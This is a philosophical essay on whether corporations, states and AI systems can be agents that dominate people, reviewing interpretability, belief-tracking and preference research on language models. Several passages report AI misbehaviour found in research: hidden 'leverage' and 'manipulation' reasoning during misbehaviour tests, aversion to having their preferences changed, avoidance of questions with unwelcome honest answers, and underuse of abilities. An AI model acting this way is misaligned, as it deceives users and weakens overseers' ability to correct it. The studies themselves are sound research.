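A voting procedure with surprising results might still fall short of agency. List has a more general argument for realism, which in condensed form runs:

1. We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives without ascribing intentional agency to them.
2. If we need to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.
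3. So we have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

The second premise applies to groups a standard that List thinks we already use in physics. Nobody has seen a gravitational field, but physicists can't explain certain phenomena without one, which is a good reason to believe that such fields exist. The justification is only provisional, since a better theory might explain the phenomena without them.

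List appeals to social science for the first premise. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents that maximise profit, and he remarks that a firm may fit this model better than any human being does. Scholars of international relations have modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. Members of a group agent may quarrel bitterly about its direction, but List still counts it as an agent so long as we need to treat the whole as one to explain what it does. He doesn't count mere crowds as group agents, or people who only act together, such as strikers.

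The first premise is the weaker one, because a model can be useful without being indispensable. Moen (2023) observes in *Groups as fictional agents* that scholars who model states as agents usually don't believe that a country or its government really is one. They use the model as a convenient abstraction from what individual people do.

### Are group agents fictions?

The jurist John Austin and the philosopher Anthony Quinton regarded statements like "Microsoft intends to increase profits" as metaphor, or as shorthand for statements about the company's managers, directors or shareholders. Thomas Hobbes had a more elaborate view, on which a group speaks only through whoever represents it. If an assembly represents the group, the voice of the majority counts as the voice of all. The problem with this rule is that a majority can contradict itself, as the managers' votes show.

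Moen accepts the problem of inconsistent majorities but denies that it creates a group mind. He relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle that we should ascribe no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. List and Pettit accept this principle, so the dispute is about whether the behaviour of individuals can explain everything groups do. Moen thinks it can, once we consider that members know the procedure and may vote with the result in mind.

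The second manager believes that the worker broke the rule but wants to keep the worker. If she knows that the company decides by the premises, she can vote "no" on whether the worker broke the rule. The third manager can similarly pretend to think the offence too minor. Both premises then fail, and the worker stays. If the company instead decides by the conclusion, and these two managers care more about having it accept the premise each of them believes than about keeping the worker, each has a reason to vote for dismissal, and the worker is dismissed.

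Moen concludes from cases like these that the members' preferences, rather than the procedure, control the decision. If the managers care most about the outcome, the worker stays under either procedure, and if they care most about the grounds, she goes under either. Whoever sets the agenda may have even more control, since a chair who wants to keep the worker can put only the question of dismissal to the vote. Manipulation is also hard to rule out, because with three or more possible results any procedure that doesn't make one person a dictator is open to it.

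Strategic voting can even make a group deny what all its members believe. Moen imagines a political party of three, all of whom accept that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two oppose cutting emissions, and vote against the scientific claim so that the party won't have to support the cuts. The members' aims explain the party's mistake, which would look inexplicable if we treated the party as a single mind, since the evidence was available to everyone.

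### The realist reply

Moen concedes that if members preferred to vote honestly, the group's attitudes would depend on its procedure, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to make sense of it. List and Pettit hope that an ethos of honesty could give members this preference, if they approved of sincere votes and disapproved of tactical ones. Moen doubts that such an ethos would work, because members would need to know one another's real opinions, and a majority that liked the result of tactical voting would have no reason to disapprove of it.

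These are reasonable doubts, but Moen's argument shows only that members often have an incentive to vote dishonestly, not how often they do. His committee example also assumes that voters know how many others support each proposition. Managers who don't know this can't be sure that they will lose by voting honestly, although they may still vote dishonestly to be safe.

Realists can also look for evidence of group agency beyond the vote. *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* locates it in a group's dealings with others. The groups we recognise as agents can make contracts and commitments, as human beings can, and so aren't merely fronts for individuals. A supplier with a ten-year contract expects the company to pay in the ninth year, even if everyone who negotiated the deal has left. That expectation makes sense only if new staff will treat the commitment as the company's own.

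A sceptic can answer that the new staff have their own reasons to honour the contract, such as keeping their jobs. They do, but the company is still part of the explanation, because their jobs depend on doing what it has committed itself to. List and Pettit compare a group's relation to its members with a person's relation to her neurons. In both cases, the same intention can survive many changes in the parts that carry it out. Moen objects that members are strategic agents and neurons are not. This objection is stronger for a committee of three, where one ambitious member may explain everything the committee does, than for a corporation of fifty thousand, where most decisions rely on policies and records that other people wrote, often years ago.

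The philosopher Carol Rovane (2014) thinks that realists should go further. She argues that rational unity always comes from effort and will, in a human life as well as in a group. If she is right, having to work at making its judgments consistent does not make a company any less an agent.

It is therefore plausible, though far from proved, that large, well-organised corporations are agents in their own right. This is much less plausible for a family firm that does whatever its owner wants, and a worker there has the owner as a master.

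### The firm as master

A large company that is allowed to dismiss staff at will can meet Pettit's other requirements for a dominator. The employment contract gives this power to the company, and the company's files and handbooks record this. Its procedures can lead it to dismiss or spare an employee for whatever reasons it chooses to accept.

Suppose the three managers resign and three others replace them. If only managers can dominate, the worker now has three new masters, even though she is exactly as vulnerable as before. It is simpler to say that the corporation has been her master throughout and only its managers have changed.

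No single manager has the power to dismiss her either. The first wanted to but couldn't have done it alone. The second and third voted to keep her, but under the premise-based procedure she still loses her job. The three managers hold the power jointly, as the sceptic may reply, but only because the company appointed them, and the company could take that power away by appointing others.

Naming only the managers also suggests the wrong remedy, kinder managers, who would leave the company's power over the worker as it was. Ending the domination requires changing what the company can do, for instance by giving her access to a tribunal that can reverse its decisions.

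The managers' own procedure isn't such a check, because however carefully they vote, the worker has no control over how the company uses its power. But the procedure affects what she could contest before a tribunal, if she had one. Suppose the company may dismiss someone for either theft or persistent lateness. One of three managers believes only that the worker stole, another believes only that she was persistently late, and the third believes neither. Two managers would dismiss her, but a majority rejects each charge. If the company counts only votes on whether to dismiss her, it will do so without accepting any ground for it, and she will have no finding to challenge. If it votes on each charge separately and follows the results, she keeps her job, and a worker it did dismiss could dispute a definite finding.

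*Against Corporate Responsibility* (Moen 2023) argues that members control what their group comes to believe and so are responsible for what it does. One can share Moen's worry about managers who hide behind a company and still accept that the company dominates people. For example, a supervisor who hands out the worst shifts as he pleases, with nobody checking, personally dominates his team, and the company dominates them all because it can sack both him and them.

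### The state

Pettit's *Republicanism* uses the Latin word *dominium* for the power of private parties over one another and *imperium* for the power of the state over its people. The company's power to dismiss belongs under *dominium*, as does a husband's power over his wife. The two kinds of domination call for different protections, and protecting people from private domination can expose them to domination by the state. Workers need laws and courts to restrain their employers, but a state strong enough to restrain a large corporation can also imprison a worker or take her house. Republicans want citizens to share control of the state, through elections and the means to contest its decisions, but they don't conclude that it should be weak.

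The state's power outlasts its officials even more clearly than a company's does. A tax debt is still owed after the inspector who assessed it retires, and a criminal law stays in force after the legislators who passed it have died. If a tyrant dies but the secret police, the files and the emergency laws are all intact, the state can still do to its subjects whatever it could do the day before. His subjects are therefore still dominated even before someone takes his place, which they would not be if domination were only a relation to particular officials. Kolodny is right that a state without its robes and badges is other people. But with the robes and badges, those people can do things that none of them could do alone, and their successors will be able to do the same.

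A state's agency also matters to some theories of legitimate rule. Applbaum argues that a state can legitimately rule free people only if it is itself a free group moral agent, but Lampert (2021) rejects his argument. The republican complaint about *imperium* doesn't depend on Applbaum's argument, because a state could have goals, beliefs and uncontrolled power without being free or moral in his sense.

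It is harder to tell whether an entire state is coherent enough to be one agent than whether a company is. Its ministries may pursue incompatible policies, and its courts may strike down what its legislature enacts. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* argues that treating even a legislature or a party as an agent hides the strategic voting and agenda control inside it. Some states may be too divided to count as agents, but that would do little to protect their subjects from domination. A police force or a security service can have its own records, aims and chain of command, and it may dominate people more completely when no higher authority is organised well enough to restrain it.

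## Whether AI systems represent the world and the people in it

A company's beliefs are fairly easy to find because its staff write them down in files and act on them. A language model has no such record, only the billions of numbers set by its training. The text it produces may be a poor guide to what it takes to be true, since the same model can play a physicist in one conversation and a flat-earther in the next. We need to settle what would count as having representational states before asking whether an AI system has them.

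### Predicting a believer and being one

For Dennett, having beliefs is nothing more than being predictable from what he calls the intentional stance. To take this stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. We do this with people all the time, but not with volcanoes, because we can predict a volcano better from physical laws. List quotes Dennett's criterion, which counts anything as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

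List is a realist about agency. He holds that an agent must actually have states that encode how things are, and that successful prediction is only evidence of such states. The two views agree about people and volcanoes, but they can disagree about machines.

We can easily predict a thermostat by treating it as something that wants the room to be at 20 degrees and turns on the heating when it believes the room is colder. But the intentional stance yields little more than this one prediction, which we could also get from knowing that a metal strip bends as it cools. So the thermostat is hardly "voluminously" predictable, and probably fails Dennett's test. It meets List's conditions more easily, if we read them literally. The strip's shape varies with the temperature, the dial holds a target, and together they work a switch, much as the cylinder-lifting robot's states steer its movements. A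 realist who wants to exclude thermostats has to explain why this arrangement isn't enough to encode anything.

The intentional stance is much more useful with a chess program. A human opponent can't follow its millions of calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen. An ordinary chess program also meets List's criterion, because it keeps a record of the board and consults it. A hypothetical program might instead store a good reply to every possible sequence of moves and look up each one, though no real computer could hold such a table. Its play would be just as predictable, so it would be an intentional system under Dennett's criterion, taken literally. List could deny that it has any beliefs about the game, since nothing in it encodes where the pieces are.

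A language model could resemble either program. We can predict much of what it writes by supposing that it believes Paris is the capital of France, and on Dennett's criterion it has beliefs to the extent that such predictions keep working. The predictions fail when the model answers the same question differently in different conversations. For a realist, neither result is decisive, because something like the lookup table might also produce good predictions, and a model with stable beliefs might not report them. List (2024) accepts in *Can AI systems have free will?* that whether AI systems have beliefs is largely an empirical matter.

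The realist standard is better here, because whether a worker has a master shouldn't depend on how well onlookers can predict the system.

### Four criteria for belief

A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises these numbers through a series of stages called layers. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next word. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability. Researchers can read or change any of the activations, which nobody can do with a human brain. But they can't use some of the usual ways of finding out what people believe, such as offering bets, because a model can't be paid if it wins.

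In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest looking inside a language model for something that marks sentences as true or false. They propose four criteria for treating such a mark as a belief, and a model can meet each of them to varying degrees.

The first is *accuracy*, which means that the marks should mostly be right where we would expect the model to know the answer. Someone interpreting an unfamiliar language starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining. Similarly, researchers can test a model on "Paris is the capital of France" but not on whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. Accuracy alone can mislead, because in a list of well-settled facts the true sentences are also the ones that are easy to verify online. Azaria and Mitchell trained a program that picked out true sentences from a model's activations with high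 accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, so the program had not been detecting truth.

*Coherence* means that the marks fit together. A model that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model shouldn't mark both claims as true. Coherence isn't enough by itself either, since a model that tracked what most Westerners believe might be just as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

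*Uniformity* means that the model marks truth in the same way whatever the subject, so that a method developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some weak evidence against it, since the activations seemed to encode truth differently for positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it makes beliefs easier for researchers to find. It matters least to domination, because a system that encoded a tenant's debts in one way and her address in another would be harder to study but could still use both against her.

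The last criterion, *use*, requires the model to rely on the marks in deciding what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. It recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then changes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that they mark the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using the belief. Use matters most for agency, since List requires an agent to act *because of* its representations.

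### A board inside a model

The classic experiment on these questions used the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games, written only as lists of moves. The model never saw a board or any rules, yet the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained version. Memory can't explain this, because another version, trained without any of the games that start with one particular opening (a quarter of all possible games), still made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

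So Othello-GPT is not a lookup table. Li and colleagues tested whether it represents the board by training a probe, a separate and much simpler program, to infer from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent on an untrained network, so most of this information must have come from training.

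A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, an observer could learn to tell the weather from the coats in a theatre's cloakroom, but the play doesn't depend on that information.

An intervention can show that the model uses the information. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed Othello-GPT's activations as if one disc on the board had changed colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Li and colleagues had already shown, with a more complicated method, that this works even for boards that no legal game could produce. Memorising which moves tend to follow which would not explain that result, because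 no sequence of legal moves leads to such a board.

The same study shows how easily researchers can miss a representation. A simple probe for black and white discs was right only about 75 per cent of the time, while one for discs belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent was right over 99 per cent of the time at the best layer. Othello-GPT had a simple representation of the board, but the first researchers missed it because they had looked for the discs' colours instead of whose discs they were.

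However, Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the model often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board appears. They suggest that it may use shortcuts when few squares are empty, though altering its representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the finding to other models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and could match the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The models had also learned similar features. But these experiments concern a tiny world that contains no people and that a list of moves describes completely.

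### Changing what a language model infers

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, intervened on models that deal with ordinary language. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models it examines.

The researchers used a method they call the Jacobian lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in the activations makes the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later, on average over a thousand sample texts. This gives one pattern for "spider", another for "ant", and so on. If the spider pattern is strongly active, the model could readily output "spider", even if it never does.

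One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The spider pattern became active, although the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the ant pattern, the model answered "6". They then tried similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as predicted in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

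The ant pattern may already contain some trace of "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer along with the animal. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. If the intermediate concept worked only by carrying the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same layers. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model, so the model seems to infer the animal first and then use it to find the number of legs.

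A belief should also be available for more than one purpose. When the researchers replaced the pattern for France with the one for China in questions about capitals, languages and continents, the answers all changed to fit China. But in 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the same kind of swap succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The models may reason about small numbers in some way that the lens doesn't detect.

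In another experiment, researchers found that a model may use a representation for some tasks but not others. They gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. Anthropic also reports that Claude still interacted normally when researchers blocked this whole set of patterns, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Fluent conversation is therefore weak evidence that a model is reasoning with such representations, which is a problem for anyone who relies only on the intentional stance.

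These results are good evidence of use but weaker evidence for the other criteria, since an active pattern for "spider" is a concept rather than a claim that the model marks as true. The pattern resembles a belief because the model uses it in an inference, treating the animal as a spider and drawing the appropriate conclusion.

### Text and the world

Sceptics say a language model deals only with text. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Emily Bender and her colleagues call such a model a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together based on which words usually follow others.

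Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system earns the reward. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for having descendants, but true beliefs about where the food was helped them do that, so humans came to track the truth about some things. Similarly, a model that predicts text about journeys may do better if something in it represents where the cities are. The Othello experiments support this reply, because Othello-GPT's training rewarded only correct predictions of moves and still produced a representation of the board.

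A related objection is that a model is only a mechanism, so it cannot have beliefs. List answers that one system can have several correct descriptions. A computer is a physical device with electricity flowing through it, but a software engineer also has to describe the programs it runs. Likewise, a person is a mass of firing neurons, but we need beliefs and desires to explain why she goes to work.

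Neither reply removes the most serious worry, that a model might represent what people write rather than what is true. An Othello transcript determines the board exactly, but a thousand web pages can repeat the same falsehood, and a model trained on them may have no way to check it. This makes models unreliable, but it doesn't prevent them from having beliefs. The delivery company's new manager also depends on text. If a driver's file is wrong, the company has a false belief about the driver and can still sack him because of it. An AI agent is in some ways better placed than a bare language model, since it can use its tools and observe the results.

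### People as choosers

The evidence so far concerns how systems represent boards, spiders and countries. Domination requires them to represent more than this, because it is power over someone's choices. A robot vacuum cleaner that blocks a doorway removes a person's option of leaving the room, but it represents her only as an obstacle. Pettit requires a dominator to be aware of its power to interfere, and a system could hardly be aware of a power over someone's choices without representing her as having choices.

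List argues that to explain someone's behaviour as that of an agent, we have to assume that she has several options, evaluates them, and picks one as a result. A dominator must be able to think of its subject in roughly this way. In Dennett's terms, it must take the intentional stance towards her. It can do so and still hold her in contempt. A slaveholder, for example, may deny that his slaves are persons but lock the gate at night because he knows that they might leave.

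Most of the relevant research on language models concerns how they represent other people's beliefs. In a standard test story, John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket, either in front of John or while he is away. The test is to predict where John will look for the book. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 versions of such stories to 41 openly available models and measured which location each model treated as more likely. Only 14 of the models were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The best were right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for human participants, and the average was 56.4 per cent, not far above guessing.

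Larger models did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. All the models in the study were small by current standards, so their scores don't show what the leading systems can do. Models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John if the story ended "John thinks the book is in the..." than if it ended "John looks for the book in the...". This supports the sceptics, because it shows that the models were responding partly to wording. But people showed the same bias to a similar degree, so sensitivity to wording doesn't rule out an understanding of what John believes.

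In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of larger models, including one with 405 billion parameters. They gave the models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one character believes a container holds. They concluded that the models label the characters, containers and drinks by order of appearance, and use these labels to look back for the right drink.

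Their most striking test used two stories, one in which the right answer was coffee and one in which it was tea. They copied activations from the tea story into the coffee story at the point where, on their theory, the model had found the label for the drink but not yet the drink itself. The answer changed to "beer", which had the same label in the coffee story as tea had in the tea story. If the activations had contained the drink itself, the answer would have changed to "tea". "Beer" was wrong for both stories, and only a model that was using the label would give it.

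The model could equally use these labels to track which lid belongs to which jar, so they aren't specifically about minds. Another of the study's experiments bears more directly on minds. When a story said that one character could not see what the other was doing, the model answered "unknown" to a question about the other's drink. When the researchers copied in activations from a version where the character could see, the model named the drink. It was therefore using a representation of who could see whom to work out who knew what. All these tests used simple stories that the model already answered correctly, and Prakash and colleagues warn against reading the results as evidence of sentience or moral agency.

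The characters in these stories have beliefs, but they don't have to choose anything, and nobody has power over them. Gurnee and colleagues report a hint of something closer to domination. In tests of whether Claude would misbehave, the lens picked up words such as "leverage" and "manipulation", even when Claude's answers didn't state that reasoning. Thinking of a fact as leverage over someone means thinking that she can choose between actions and is likely to respond to pressure. But finding such a word active inside the model doesn't show that the model has worked out what her options are.

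An intervention could test this more directly. Suppose a model negotiates rent for a landlord, and its instructions imply that the tenant has nowhere else to go. Researchers could look for activations that encode her lack of alternatives, change them to encode that she has another flat available, and see whether the model proposes a lower rent. If it did, it would be representing her options and using them to decide how to treat her.

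Even a model that passed this test might not use the ability in routine work. When Claude only had to break lines of text at the right width, Gurnee and colleagues found no active patterns for the length of a line, but these patterns appeared when they asked how long the line was. A model that ranks job applicants might similarly never represent what else an applicant could do, although it could answer if someone asked. The model might still be aware of its power in Pettit's sense, since an employer still knows that he can sack people when he is thinking about something else. But the employer's knowledge affects how he behaves at other times, whereas the model's might never affect how it treats an applicant.

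## Whether AI systems have goals and pursue them consistently

Besides representations, agency in List's sense requires motivational states, or goals, and a capacity to act on them. A model could represent that a tenant has nowhere else to live without having the goal of raising her rent. Researchers usually test for goals and rationality together, because they can identify a system's goal only by finding a pattern in what it does.

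### Four things called a goal

Someone who says that an AI system has a goal may mean any of these:

- the *training objective*, which is the score that the training process pushes the system to raise, such as its accuracy in predicting text or the approval of human raters;
- the *instruction* in the prompt, such as "get the best rent you can for this flat";
- a *learned disposition*, which is a tendency that training leaves behind, whether or not anyone intended it;
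- a *standing aim*, which is a state of affairs that the system works towards across many tasks and conversations, whatever its instructions.

The training objective belongs to the training process, so it is not a motive of the model. Training rewarded Othello-GPT for predicting moves, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the model represents correct prediction as something to bring about. A model may also do something that its training did not reward. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two ways a model can go systematically wrong. Its average behaviour may depart from the training objective, or the training objective may depart from what the developers intended.

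An instruction is only text until the system acts on it. Suppose an AI agent is told to get the best rent for a flat. It looks up rents nearby, makes an offer, and tries a different argument when the tenant refuses. These varied steps all serve one result, as the cylinder-lifting robot's movements do, so the agent has a goal in List's sense while the task lasts. This goal could motivate a dominator. If the agent also had the power to evict the tenant, it might threaten her or leave her alone, depending on which would bring in more rent.

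A learned disposition may be just a manner of behaving. A landlord who is always curt with his tenants doesn't have curtness as a goal. A disposition becomes a motive only if the system takes different steps in different circumstances to reach the same result. A standing aim meets this requirement by definition. Many people fear that a superintelligence would have such an aim, but this is the hardest kind of goal to find evidence for.

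### Borrowed goals

A goal that a user typed into a prompt may still be the system's own, since corporations also get their goals from other people. The founders of a railway company write its purposes into a charter, and a century later directors who never met them are still running trains. The aim is now the company's own because the company's decisions depend on it. Human beings take on other people's goals too. An overseer on a plantation may want the cotton in by Friday only because the owner ordered it. If the slaves have no check on how the overseer treats them, he still dominates them, and so does the owner.

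A company's goals usually last longer than a model's. A company normally changes its charter by a formal procedure, while a user can give a model the opposite instruction a minute later. The same model may bargain for a landlord in the morning and for a tenant in the afternoon. A law firm also takes on both kinds of client, but its partners' wish for fees explains why. A model may have nothing comparable except a disposition to follow instructions. This makes its goal temporary, but doesn't make it someone else's while the model is pursuing it.

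Developers can also give a model goals that outlast a prompt. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained an open model to have particular levels of risk tolerance, and its choices then closely matched those targets. Such a goal still comes from someone else, as an instruction does, but nobody has to repeat it. This leaves open whether an agent that cannot give up a goal is free to choose between using its power and refraining.

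### How to measure goal-directedness

Dennett's test for agency is whether treating something as having goals helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this test into a number by comparing a prediction that assumes the system chooses at random with one that assumes it is trying to maximise a utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is. The more the second prediction improves on the first, the more goal-directed the system is with respect to that utility function.

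Agents are not always good at getting what they want, so the second prediction can't assume perfect play. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the behaviour that is as random as possible while still reaching that level on average. They then use the level that best predicts the system. If *n* actions are available, the score for a single decision is the average, over what the system actually does, of

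ln(probability that the best goal-based model gives to the action) − ln(1/*n*)

and a system that makes several decisions gets the sum of these scores.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which has cheese on it. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. On the goal-based models, the probability that the mouse goes towards the cheese is

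e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures how reliably the mouse gets what it wants. If β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as β grows, it approaches certain success. The best fit here is β = ln 2, which gives 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½, or about −0.69. The mouse therefore scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that never missed the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

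Another mouse that always goes left would be perfectly predictable, but it would find the cheese only half the time, and assuming that it wants the cheese wouldn't improve our predictions. It would score zero, as would a mechanical arm that sweeps the same way whether or not a cylinder has fallen. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 0.69, because the measure also counts consistent avoidance as evidence of a goal.

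The score depends heavily on which outcomes researchers consider. Any system that always acts the same way in the same circumstances can get a perfect score if the "outcome" is its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Researchers would have to look at the effects of the text, such as whether the tenant signs the lease. They may not have to wait long, because a system that can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one must appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome. For example, an AI system trying to affect what happens next year should already be trying to affect what happens tomorrow.

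A low score for goal-directedness is weak evidence that a system has no goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a simple computer world where an agent had to reach a target area without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target, even an agent that played perfectly scored lower, because reaching the target was then weaker evidence that it was trying to. Similarly, a kindly master whose slaves already do everything he wants would give an observer little evidence of his goals.

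### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has cyclical preferences. No utility function fits these preferences, because tea would need a higher number than coffee, and therefore than water, but water would need a higher number than tea.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such cycles in 23 language models. They described 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a fall in global poverty, and asked the models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent.

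A fitted utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing; GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

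Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models were more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, and more averse to having their own preferences changed in future. The second aversion is what one would expect of a system with standing aims, although they found no sign that models actively resist such changes. The first would be reassuring, but a system that held coercive power reluctantly would still dominate people.

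Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such rankings show anything stable. They suspected that GPT-4o ranked nationalities only because the question forced it to choose. It again valued lives unequally when all four possible answers favoured one country's people over another's, but when they added a fifth answer, "no preference", it chose that for every pair of countries.

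They also put survey questions to five models and changed only the format, for instance by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. This often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. In a simulated hiring task, the models rated cover letters differently if they had to give reasons first, or if the prompt called them a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

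These results conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same when they varied the questions' wording, the language and the labels on the options. Khan and colleagues instead changed which answers were available when they retested the ranking of nationalities. Someone who says that all lives matter equally may still favour her compatriots when she has to choose, so she can have a preference that only some kinds of question reveal. Khan and colleagues also didn't recalculate the trade-off between ten lives and one, and a habit of breaking ties would not explain that trade-off. However, a preference that disappears whenever a neutral answer is available may make little difference to what a model does.

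Economists who apply similar tests to language models also reach different conclusions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* broadly supports treating models as agents with stable and measurable preferences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results vary too much with the prompt, the model and the subject to be evidence of a stable utility function, though they are useful for diagnosing a particular system.

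### Whether the preferences are motives

Even a perfectly coherent ranking might not be a motive. Someone can rank every team in a football league without caring who wins.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work for the outcomes they prefer. They ranked seven models' preferences among outcomes by much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues, and the rankings correctly predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model worked under two versions of the prompt, one promising an outcome it ranked high and the other an outcome it ranked low. Other language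 models judged the entries without seeing the promise. Leaving out ties, they preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The models could do better work when the prompt urged them to make an effort, and judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. The sponsor's plans also had some effect, since the models' entries for plainly harmful causes won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no sponsor. The quality of their work therefore depended on urging and on harm, but not on their own rankings. One would expect this if training had given the models dispositions to follow instructions and avoid harm, while the rankings reflected only a stable way of answering questions.

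Choices that have consequences for the model give better evidence of its preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models generally chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. They also strongly avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger preferences, with fewer cycles in them.

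Few of these preferences look like motives for dominating people. An aversion to tedium concerns the model's own work, not how anyone else should live. An aversion to unwelcome truths is closer to such a motive, because misrepresenting someone's options is a form of interference. But the models in this experiment only chose to answer a different question. They would have a goal of keeping people ignorant if they also tried other ways to hide the truth when avoiding the question failed.

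### Effort and error

If an AI agent gets its goal from an instruction, we need to know how well it pursues that goal. A poor result may come from a lack of ability or a lack of effort. To separate them, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of the abilities it shows elsewhere:

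goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

Suppose that stacking two blocks at random gives a tower of 15 centimetres on average. On Everitt's measure, a model that could build an 18-centimetre tower but builds a 17-centimetre one scores two-thirds, because it gains two of the three centimetres it could have gained over random stacking. A clumsier model that can manage only 16 centimetres, and does, scores 1. Everitt's measure depends on how fully a model uses its abilities, whereas MacDermott's depends on how well a goal predicts the model's behaviour, so a clumsy but committed agent may score higher on Everitt's.

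Everitt and colleagues tested eight models on building towers from up to five blocks. In some tasks, the models could learn the blocks' heights only from unreliable measurements. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then did not. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

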